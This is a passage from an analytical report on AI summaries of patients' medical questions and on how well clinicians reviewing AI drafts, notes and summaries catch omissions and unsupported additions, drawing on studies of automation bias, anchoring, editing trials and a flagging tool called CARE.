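A question's slant has a smaller effect. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, wrote 6,614 pairs of questions from templates, such as whether a treatment is safe and whether it is dangerous. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both versions using the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model judged that the two answers reached the same conclusion about the treatment 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the models answered the positive version twice. The slant therefore accounts for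 about four of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. The gap was about the same for technical and plain language, but it grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several messages.

A detail that a summariser drops is easier to recover than one the patient never wrote down, because it is still in the original message. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example "What should I take for a headache?", where the safe answer depends on the person's other medicines and medical history. People often leave such details out when they consult a chatbot. Rewriting the question can't recover them, so the proposed system asks the patient for them.

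*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on questions from people practising wound care at home. Extra context about the procedure reduced errors in all seven, but every model still made some.

### When a clinician reads the summary first

A summary can change how urgent a message looks before a clinician opens it. In another message in Basu and colleagues' dataset, a man asked about manic depression, now usually called bipolar disorder. He wrote that he sometimes wondered whether it would be better to end it all, and asked who in the UK he could talk to in confidence. BART and the expert who wrote the reference summary both described this as a question about the symptoms, causes and treatments of manic depression. Llama 3.1 8B changed the suicidal thoughts to "rare intrusive thoughts". DeepSeek 7B kept them as "infrequent suicidal thoughts", but none of the summaries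 included his request for someone to talk to.

A clinician who saw BART's version in a list would expect a request for general information and might leave it until later. DeepSeek's version would give the same clinician a reason to open the message at once.

The closest experiment, in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), started with 100 written medical exam and dermatology cases instead of patients' questions. Two copies of GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's side as a third-person summary. Medical students read one version of each case and decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or other resource.

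When the students read the summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing the problem at home over 30% more often and recommended tests or other resources about 20% less often. They also agreed with each other less. The four language models in the study barely changed their recommendations, so a developer who used models in place of clinicians would have missed the effect.

The summarising step may not have caused the shift in recommendations. The researchers had told GPT-4 only to change the patient's answers from the first person to the third, and the students' recommendations moved in the same direction when they read the conversations instead of the summaries. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so details could have gone missing before GPT-4 wrote any summary. The researchers also didn't judge which recommendations were right. Some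 of the original cases may have prompted unnecessary tests, in which case fewer tests would be an improvement.

No student saw both a summary and the original case, so the experiment can't show whether reading the full text afterwards would have corrected a first impression.

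## What a reviewer would have to do to catch the error

Hospitals, clinics and software companies usually rely on a person to catch a bad AI summary before it affects a patient. To correct a bad summary of a patient's question, the reviewer must have the original message, read it, notice that the summary differs from it, recognise that the difference would change the answer, and have time to fix it. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the reviewer corrects about 59% (0.9⁵) of the bad summaries.

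Whether the reviewer can see the patient's original message depends on the system. Staff using the Accurx inbox can open the full request. In Hosen and colleagues' competition system, the answering model never receives the message, and a clinician given the same material could not check the short question. The reviewer also needs medical knowledge to recognise that a difference matters. A receptionist might notice that a summary has "current treatments" where the patient wrote "Vidaza" but have no reason to think the drug's name is important. Even a doctor who sees the problem may not correct it when other patients are waiting.

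### What the summary alone can reveal

Someone who reads only the summary can use general knowledge to catch an implausible addition, such as a height of 1717 cm. General knowledge doesn't help with a plausible addition, such as the staphylococcus infection that GPT-3 added when summarizing a message about skin sores, because many people with sores do have one.

A plausible omission is at least as hard to spot. "What are the treatments for vomiting?" is an ordinary question that doesn't show the patient is eight months old. A careful reader might wonder about the age, but many messages don't give one. A fixed format would help a little, because a blank line for age would give the reader a reason to open the original message. But it would help only with details the designer had thought of, and few forms would have a line for wanting to talk to someone in confidence, as the man with suicidal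 thoughts did.

A reader can find plausible errors like these only by opening the message.

### The conflict between saving time and catching errors

Opening the message uses up the time that the summary was supposed to save. A simple model shows how much. Let e be the share of summaries that are distorted, meaning that they are unfaithful or omit a detail that would change the answer. Let c be the share of summaries that the reviewer compares with the original, and d the share of distorted summaries that the reviewer catches and corrects when comparing. The reviewer then catches a share cd of the distorted summaries, and the share of all summaries that are distorted and get through is:

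e(1 − cd)

Suppose the original takes tₛ seconds to read and the summary tₘ. Without summaries, every message takes tₛ. With them, the reviewer spends tₘ on every summary and another tₛ on the share c, so the time saved per message is:

tₛ − (tₘ + c·tₛ) = (1 − c)tₛ − tₘ

Suppose e = 0.2, c = 0.5, d = 0.8, tₛ = 60 seconds and tₘ = 10 seconds. The reviewer saves 20 seconds a message. Of 1,000 summaries, 200 are distorted, and the reviewer compares 100 of those and catches 80. The other 120 get through, 100 because the reviewer didn't compare them and 20 because the reviewer compared them but missed the error. The value of e is near the low end of what doctors found in older models' summaries, and the other values are guesses.

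| Share compared with the original | Time saved per message | Distorted summaries that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 seconds | 200 |
| A quarter | 35 seconds | 160 |
| Half | 20 seconds | 120 |
| Three quarters | 5 seconds | 80 |
| All | 10 seconds lost | 40 |

With these numbers, each extra second saved lets through 2.7 more distorted summaries per 1,000. When the reviewer compares 83% of the summaries, the time saved falls to zero and 67 distorted summaries per 1,000 still get through.

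In the model, the reviewer chooses which messages to open without any clue about which summaries are distorted, d stays the same however many they open, and nobody catches an error from the summary alone. Corrections are also assumed to take no extra time, and the reviewer never makes a good summary worse. The model leaves out the mistakes clinicians make when they read long messages unaided, so the 120 errors should be compared with some number above zero.

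The time a summary saves depends heavily on the length of the message. At an ordinary adult reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 240-word message takes 60 seconds to read. The average message in MeQSum has 59 words and takes about 15 seconds, and its summary takes two or three. Compared with reading such messages without summaries, reading every summary and checking half of them against the originals saves an average of about five seconds per message, while checking all of them adds less than three. A clinic whose patients write briefly could therefore read every message in full. The conflict between saving time and catching errors is greatest for long, disordered messages, which also contain the most details that a summary could lose.

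*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI answers to clinical questions. A physician who checks an answer by reading the studies, interpreting them and reaching a conclusion has done much of the work the AI was meant to save. Checking a summary of a patient's question is far easier because the only source is one message, but reading that message is the only work the summary saves.

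### Automation bias

The values of c and d also depend on how people behave when a machine has done the task first. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People then overlook problems that the machine didn't point out, or follow the machine when it is wrong. A clinician would make the first mistake by assuming that a patient's message contains nothing urgent because the summary mentions nothing urgent.

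None of the main experiments on automation bias used question summaries. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) tested simulated prescribing software that sometimes gave false alerts. Depending on the task, 52% to 66% of participants acted on them. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so participants would have made other errors without the software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The computer's label normally appears on the tracing, so the clinicians could probably see the tracing when they accepted it. They rejected the label in the other three quarters of cases, which is a fair argument for review.

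*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them had the original image and looked at it, so meeting the first two conditions for review did not ensure that they met the third.

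Researchers differ on when automation bias occurs. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked complacency, or poor monitoring of a machine, to competing tasks. Lyell and Coiera, in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when the output was hard to verify. A clinician clearing an inbox between appointments has competing tasks, and while they can easily verify an added diagnosis, checking for an omission is harder.

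Training may not solve the problem. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot. Half of them had access to accurate suggestions throughout, while the others had suggestions with planted errors in three cases. Reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. In one case, the chatbot suggested the nerve disease ALS and cited a muscle test that was not in the case file. A physician could have caught this extrinsic error by looking for the test.

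The trial can't show whether the training made a difference, because every participant had it, although Ashoo reports that it made none. The gap in scores probably understates the effect of reading a wrong suggestion, since half of the cases had no planted error and only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

### Anchoring on the summary

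People can also give too much weight to whatever they see first, even if no machine is involved. This is called anchoring. In a famous experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

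People have much more reason to rely on a summary than on a wheel of fortune, so a summary could influence them more. A clinician who has read "What are the treatments for vomiting?" may picture an adult, then skim the parent's message to see which medicine to suggest. The child's age, eight months, is hard to miss in a short message, but a drug name in the middle of a long one is easier to miss, especially if the summary has already given the clinician a clear idea of the question.

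Reading the message first would avoid this, but then the summary would save no time. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, similarly recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before consulting AI about a diagnosis.

There is only weak evidence that it helps to make a judgement before seeing the AI's. Bihorac describes a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. The AI can also anchor on the physician's opinion. In 58 exchanges from the first trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's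 diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it had not.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may likewise become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift.

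In the model, this means c and d are likely to fall as e falls. A better summariser can still be safer overall, because the share of all summaries that are distorted and get through can never exceed e. If e fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and the reviewer stopped checking altogether, 100 distorted summaries per 1,000 would get through, compared with 120 in the original example. But a clinic could no longer count review as a second safeguard, and a patient whose summary was wrong would be less likely to have the error caught than before.

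### Whether the errors add up

Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, probably Brode's review, argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. The paper concerns clinical reasoning with chatbots, but errors could accumulate with question summaries too, in two ways.

The model and the clinician reviewing its summary may make the same mistake. A model drops the baby's age partly because most questions about treating vomiting don't depend on it, and a hurried clinician may also assume the usual case. Reviewers would then be least likely to catch the distortions that the model tends to produce.

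The second is that a reviewer can distort a good summary. Let f be the share of good summaries that the reviewer distorts when comparing them with the original. This adds (1 − e)cf to the share of distorted summaries. With f = 0.02 and the earlier numbers, it adds 8 per 1,000, far fewer than the 80 that the reviewer fixes. Review reduces the total only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. If only 1% of summaries were distorted, a reviewer who distorted 2% of the good ones would add more errors than they fixed, even if they caught every existing error.

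Emanuel and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *JAMA* in August 2026. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care in five cognitive tasks than physicians, whether the physicians work alone or control the AI's work. Nobody has shown that AI alone is already better at summarizing patients' questions. A reviewer who has the patient's short message open should also rarely make its summary worse.

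### Aiming review at risky messages

A clinic could use software to choose which messages the reviewer opens. Suppose the software does as well as Fox and colleagues' best omission check for consultation notes, flagging 36.9% of the distorted summaries and 6.2% of the good ones. With e = 0.2 and d = 0.8, the reviewer would open about 12% of the messages, save an average of 43 seconds per message, and let through 141 distorted summaries per 1,000 messages. Opening the same number at random would let 180 through. Even a weak check therefore reduces the number of distorted summaries that get through without requiring the reviewer to open more messages, although 141 is still a lot.

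The software should check for risk in the patient's message, because the summary may have omitted the warning sign. A clinic could require staff to read every message that mentions a baby, pregnancy, self-harm or a high-risk drug, or that exceeds a certain length. These rules would miss some risky messages, but they would not depend on the quality of the summary.

Another option is to make comparison faster, for instance by highlighting the parts of the message that the summary left out. Slides from NASA describe the same general conflict, in which more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, and propose transparency as a remedy. In a medical test of transparency reported by Bihorac, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points,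 and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. Highlighting might work better for text, because highlighted words are easier to interpret than highlighted areas of an X-ray.

Review works best when the reader has the original message and enough time. Comparing a ten-word summary with a 60-word message is much easier than reading a mammogram, and such a reader may catch nearly every contradiction and addition. That would justify using summaries to sort an inbox, provided that someone reads each message in full before giving advice, but not claiming that they save reading time.

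### Measuring whether review works

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure e, c and d together in the same clinic, using the errors that its summariser actually makes. To estimate e, doctors would have to compare a random sample of summaries with the messages. The software could provide a rough estimate of c by recording whether staff opened each message and for how long.

Time spent or number of clicks alone could mislead someone judging how thoroughly a reviewer checked. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, participants who had been warned about system errors spent 121 seconds on one level of the system, compared with 234 for the control group, but clicked slightly more often. A reviewer who had a patient's message open for 30 seconds may not have compared it with the summary.

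A trial could randomly assign clinicians to read only the patient's message, only the summary, or both, and have doctors judge whether the clinicians' advice answers the patient's question. The message-only group would show how many details clinicians miss without AI, and the group given both would show whether reading the message corrects a first impression from the summary.

When errors are rare, the detection rate d is the hardest quantity to measure. If d is about 0.8, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 distorted summaries that reviewers have compared with the original. If 2% of summaries are distorted (e = 0.02), the study needs at least 12,300 messages. Researchers can plant errors to make the study smaller, but reviewers who see an error in every third or fourth summary are likely to be more alert than usual, so the measured detection rate may be too high.

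## Experiments with clinicians who check AI text

Experiments on how well clinicians check AI text have used replies to patients, discharge summaries and consultation notes. Their results apply only partly to summaries of patients' questions, which these experiments did not test.

Clinicians check reply drafts in the same setting as question summaries, working through an inbox where they can see the patient's message. But drafts give medical advice, so finding their errors may require medical knowledge, whereas checking a question summary mostly means comparing it with the message. Checking discharge summaries and consultation notes also means comparing them with their sources, but those sources can run to hundreds of sentences.

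A 60-word message is much easier to check, so clinicians might catch more errors in question summaries than they did in these experiments, if they open the message. The way they treat text that reads well and is mostly right probably carries over best.

### Errors that physicians left in reply drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers then checked whether each physician had edited out the error before "sending" the reply, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

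The average physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, so one unusually hard error can't explain the average. But four errors are very few, and another four might have given a different result.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. Fewer agreed that they were safe to use (75%) or accurate (70%). At least four of the 20 physicians therefore called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate.

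The study measured corrections, so a physician who noticed a problem but thought it too small to fix counts as having missed it. Some of the errors were omissions of advice, which are harder to notice than a detail missing from a question summary. The detection rate of one third is therefore probably too low for question summaries that a clinician compares with the patient's message. It is more relevant to a clinician who trusts the summary and skims.

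An older experiment, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), compared edited AI drafts with replies that the same doctors had written themselves. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions unaided, and later reviewed and edited GPT-4's answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They thought a human had written 31% of GPT-4's answers.

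Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that the oncologists considered 82.1% of the unedited drafts safe and 58.3% acceptable to send without changes. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk and 0.6% could pose a risk of death, usually because the draft did not tell the patient to seek care urgently. All these percentages fit a total of 156 ratings, so the 0.6% is probably a single rating.

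The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' own answers. The oncologists often kept the draft's educational material, perhaps because it was useful and they would not have had time to write it themselves. Seeing the draft may also have made them less likely to think of what they would have said without it. The similarity alone can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many of the dangerous drafts the oncologists fixed.

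Drafts have improved since then. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate three drafts for each of 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's built-in drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing, but the study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. Better drafts contain fewer errors, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

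### What doctors change and what they let stand

When doctors edit AI drafts, most of the time they save comes from the drafts they leave unchanged. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third told the model what to change in its draft. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

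| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft edited through instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that the doctor changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Doctors took about as long to edit a draft directly as to write an answer themselves. Based on the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. A typical draft had roughly 60 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read, so the doctors had time to read most drafts once but not to think about them for long.

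The doctors admitted leaving in some advice they disagreed with. One doctor kept a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair in the shower or bath a week after surgery. The doctor would have said two weeks but left the advice because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor said the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". A clinician checking a question summary might similarly accept "prolonged symptoms" where the patient wrote "longer than 13 days", although the number could affect the advice.

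Doctors who edited directly mostly made the drafts shorter. Sharma and colleagues counted 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. This makes sense for wordy drafts, and it is also consistent with the difficulty of noticing what a text leaves out. A ten-word question summary would need additions instead, since its most likely fault is a missing detail.

Correcting one fault can also create another. GPT-4o was asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and it answered that they do not. One doctor changed this to say that they do use needles for some steps. Another told the model to remove the sentence, which eliminated the false statement but left the patient's question without a direct answer. The first doctor's correction was better for the patient, though a study that counted only false statements would score both edits as successes.

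When doctors edited answers by giving the model instructions, it introduced further errors. In five cases it did not carry out the instructions as intended. For example, when told to remove the third sentence of an answer, it deleted the second. The software highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these errors. A clinic that let staff correct question summaries this way would need a similar display, because staff would have to check each rewrite for new errors.

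Raters judged the edited AI drafts less harmful than answers written from scratch, but they didn't score the drafts before editing, so the study can't show whether the doctors' editing helped. It also can't show whether doctors notice when a draft ignores something in a particular patient's message, because the questions were general ones, such as whether a patient can swim after surgery.

### Additions that doctors removed and abbreviations they missed

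A trial in a children's emergency department gives better evidence, because researchers counted the errors a model made in real discharge documents and checked which ones the doctors removed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that they randomly assigned 153 children to documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

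Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added. But they corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly.

| Type of error | Corrected | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

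The ranges are approximate 95% intervals that treat every error as independent. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater if several errors came from the same document or doctor, but the gap is still large.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation contradicts the source, so it is an intrinsic error. A doctor can in principle find it by comparing the two texts, but it may not look like a contradiction. Suppose a note says "MS", meaning mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and the model writes "multiple sclerosis". That is a standard meaning of the letters, and it appears exactly where the abbreviation stood, so the doctor has to work out what the original writer meant. An extra sentence about a symptom, by contrast, has no counterpart in the notes.

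This makes it less likely that a clinician with a short message open would catch nearly every contradiction. A clinician would probably notice "start warfarin" in place of "stop warfarin", but might miss a summary changing a patient's abbreviation, misspelt drug name or everyday term into the wrong medical word, because the change looks like the tidying-up a summary is supposed to do.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. That is reassuring about the errors that got through, but with only 58 AI drafts, a true rate of up to about 5% could still have produced none. Families in both groups understood the records about equally well. The groups differed by −0.01 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.10) on the measure of whether families' understanding matched the record.

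The emergency department doctors changed 83% of these drafts, while the eye doctors who edited directly changed only 24% of theirs. A hospital that judged review by how often doctors edit would rate the emergency department highly but miss that most of the wrong expansions stayed in. Yesil rightly recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that remain.

### When editing did not make the text better

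Even extensive editing by reviewers may not improve the result. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, that takes a patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then wrote a draft message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan.

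Twenty experienced primary care physicians oversaw this work. Their screen showed the full transcript beside the note and the draft message. They could edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. They also reviewed notes on the same scenarios by less experienced physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who had written each note. Other physicians later rated the text before and after the edits.

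The overseeing physicians sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits to AMIE's notes improved the diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in about 12 scenarios when the less experienced physicians had written the notes, and in about 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. The edits to AMIE's notes produced no statistically significant improvement across the measures of diagnosis and planned care.

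AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement, which may explain part of the difference. An automatic grader judged its leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the less experienced physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseers also often shortened AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and raters may have valued those reasons. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the overseers and raters may have had different readers in mind. Some edits served the patient, while others served the next doctor or the billing department.

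However, the raters judged the overseeing physician's decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases. A common objection was that the physician had not edited the notes appropriately.

Vedadi and colleagues also checked the notes for statements that the consultation did not support. The rate was 12.5% for AMIE, 21% for the less experienced physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They report that the overseers consistently corrected these errors, but they base this on reading through cases and did not publish a count of errors found and missed, so it is weaker evidence than the counts from the emergency department.

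In one example, AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, then cited the absence of such pain as a reason why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. An overseer who read only the note would have found the argument convincing, because pain there is a typical sign of an inflamed gallbladder. To catch the error, the overseer had to find the mention of pain in the transcript, which was on the same screen.

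Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians in an earlier study needed for a full consultation by text. But the reviewing physicians found the work demanding, and AMIE's longer notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes.

A study of emergency discharge notes in South Korea also compared text before and after editing. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and with a model's help. On a five-point scale, completeness averaged 4.03 for the handwritten notes, 4.34 for the model's unedited drafts and 4.23 for the drafts after physicians edited them. The small drop after editing may reflect sensible cuts, but it also fits the pattern among the eye doctors, who deleted far more than they added.

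### Showing the reviewer where to look

Software could point out omissions if clinicians tend to miss them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a program that shows clinicians which sentences in a medical summary the source may not support, and which important sentences in the source the summary may have left out. They tested it on summaries of consultations, hospital stays, chest X-rays and research articles, but not of patients' questions.

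Unlike most automatic checks, CARE comes with a statistical guarantee. The researchers first collect calibration documents, on which they count errors before setting the program's thresholds. For these documents, GPT-5 labels whether the source supports each summary sentence, whether each source sentence is important enough to keep, and whether the summary covers that sentence. An omission is an important source sentence that the summary does not cover.

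A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scores the same sentences five times, and CARE averages the scores. It will also do this scoring for new documents. CARE flags a summary sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold, λ. Raising λ produces more flags and misses fewer errors. CARE picks the lowest λ that satisfies:

[n/(n + 1)] · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration documents, R is the share of them with at least one unsupported sentence left unflagged, and α is the risk the user will accept. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the next document also having an unflagged unsupported sentence. With 350 documents and α set at 0.15, at most 51 of the documents may have such a sentence. If new documents resemble the calibration set, the chance that CARE misses an unsupported sentence in a new one is then at most 15%.

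CARE uses two thresholds for omissions because it should flag a source sentence only if the sentence seems both important and missing from the summary. The program tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, which flags every sentence. For each pair, it tests statistically whether the average share of omissions left unflagged is below α. It stops at the first pair that fails, then chooses the pair that gives clinicians the least to read from those that passed. With 95% confidence, the average share of omissions left unflagged in similar documents will be no more than α.

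The importance and coverage thresholds have to pass the test together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, the average share of omissions left unflagged rose to between 19% and 50%.

A guarantee of 15% could be much weaker than it sounds for question summaries, because a document without omissions counts as having none left unflagged, which lowers the average. Suppose 20% of question summaries leave out one important detail and the rest leave out none. A program that missed three quarters of those omissions would still meet the target, with an average of 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. For the guarantee to be useful, a clinic would have to set α well below the share of summaries with omissions.

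The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels of what is important, which are based partly on a single reference summary. When two clinicians labelled 15 consultations themselves, CARE failed to flag an average of 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. As with question summaries, the clinicians disagreed about which details mattered. To meet the 15% target, CARE had to flag 29% of the sentences in consultations and 62% of those in hospital records, so reviewers would still have a lot to read.

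### What clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues then had three clinicians review 25 documents each. The program's flags appeared in a randomly chosen 37 of the 75 reviews. The clinicians marked important source sentences that they thought were missing from the summary and edited it.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
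| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Average time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

In the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, an omission counts as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician did not mark it. Such omissions account for 18.7 of the 28.6 points. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by the other 9.9 points, with a p-value of 0.08 in a one-sided test, which considered only whether flags helped. A two-sided test, which would also allow for flags making clinicians worse, would give a p-value of roughly 0.16.

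Detection rates varied more between the three clinicians than they did with and without flags. With flags, the clinicians' rates rose from 70% to 71%, from 63% to 76%, and from 20% to 33%. All three co-authored the study, so they knew what the flags were meant to do and may have tried harder than other doctors would. They also saw flags from an earlier version of CARE, not the version with the published guarantee.

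The flags made no measurable difference to the final summaries, which matter most for patients. In GPT-5's recheck of 70 edited summaries, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't. The flags probably didn't cause this difference, because in the reviews with flags, clinicians edited 51% of the unsupported sentences that CARE had flagged and 58% of those it had not.

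One reason may be the number of false alarms, since a doctor who disagrees with most of the flags has little reason to act on the next one. A review had about 25 omission flags, and only four or five of them (17.7%) pointed to real omissions according to GPT-5's labels. Only 15.2% of the omissions that clinicians marked themselves matched those labels, so GPT-5 and the clinicians often disagreed about what the summary should have included.

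A patient's message has only a few sentences, so it would produce fewer flags to read. But a one-sentence summary has to leave out most of the message, so many of those flags could be false alarms too.

### How a good overall impression hides an error

Many studies ask people for a single judgment of a whole summary. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people do not consistently apply this rule. They studied general summaries, mostly of news, not medical ones.

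Suppose one of a summary's three sentences is wrong. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the lowest score is 0, so the summary fails under the strict rule. The average is 0.67, so someone judging by overall impression might pass it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five language models score each sentence separately in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They then compared the human labels with both the lowest score and the average.

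In two collections, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average score than with the lowest score for all five models. In the largest collection, which has 20,000 examples, the correlation for the most accurate model was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the lowest score. In the other two collections, the average correlated more strongly with the human labels for only three of the five models.

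Zhang, Feng and Zhou checked a sample of sentences by hand and calculated that the models made too few errors to account for the result. Model errors alone could have made the average look better, because when a model wrongly marks one good sentence as unsupported, the lowest score drops to 0 while the average drops only a little.

The researchers also looked at summaries that people had judged faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries judged faithful, depending on the collection. When a person checked samples of the flagged sentences, 50% to 89% were unsupported, so the original readers had missed real errors.

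Correct details in a one-sentence question summary can offset a wrong one in a reader's judgment, just as good sentences can offset a bad one in a longer summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated the test on the separate claims within single sentences and found that human labels again followed the average. A reader could therefore accept "Can a 71-year-old woman on warfarin take vitamin K tablets for her atrial fibrillation?" because the age, the sex and both substances are right, even though the message never mentions atrial fibrillation.

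This bias also matters for experiments on review. An independent rater who scores a whole note out of five may give the same score before and after someone removes one false sentence, so Vedadi and colleagues' ratings might not reflect some useful corrections. Counting individual errors, as the researchers in the emergency department study did, avoids the problem.

### How far the designs can be trusted

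The experiments differ in the errors that reviewers faced and in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Text checked | Errors | Reviewers | Comparison with unedited AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Reply drafts | Four faulty drafts among 18 | 20 | Counted whether edits removed known errors |
| Chen, Guevara and colleagues | Reply drafts for invented patients | GPT-4's own | 6 | Length and content |
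| Sharma and colleagues | Answers to general questions | GPT-4o's own | 9 | None for quality or harm |
| Trial reported by Yesil | Discharge documents for real patients | The model's own | Emergency doctors | Counted errors before and after |
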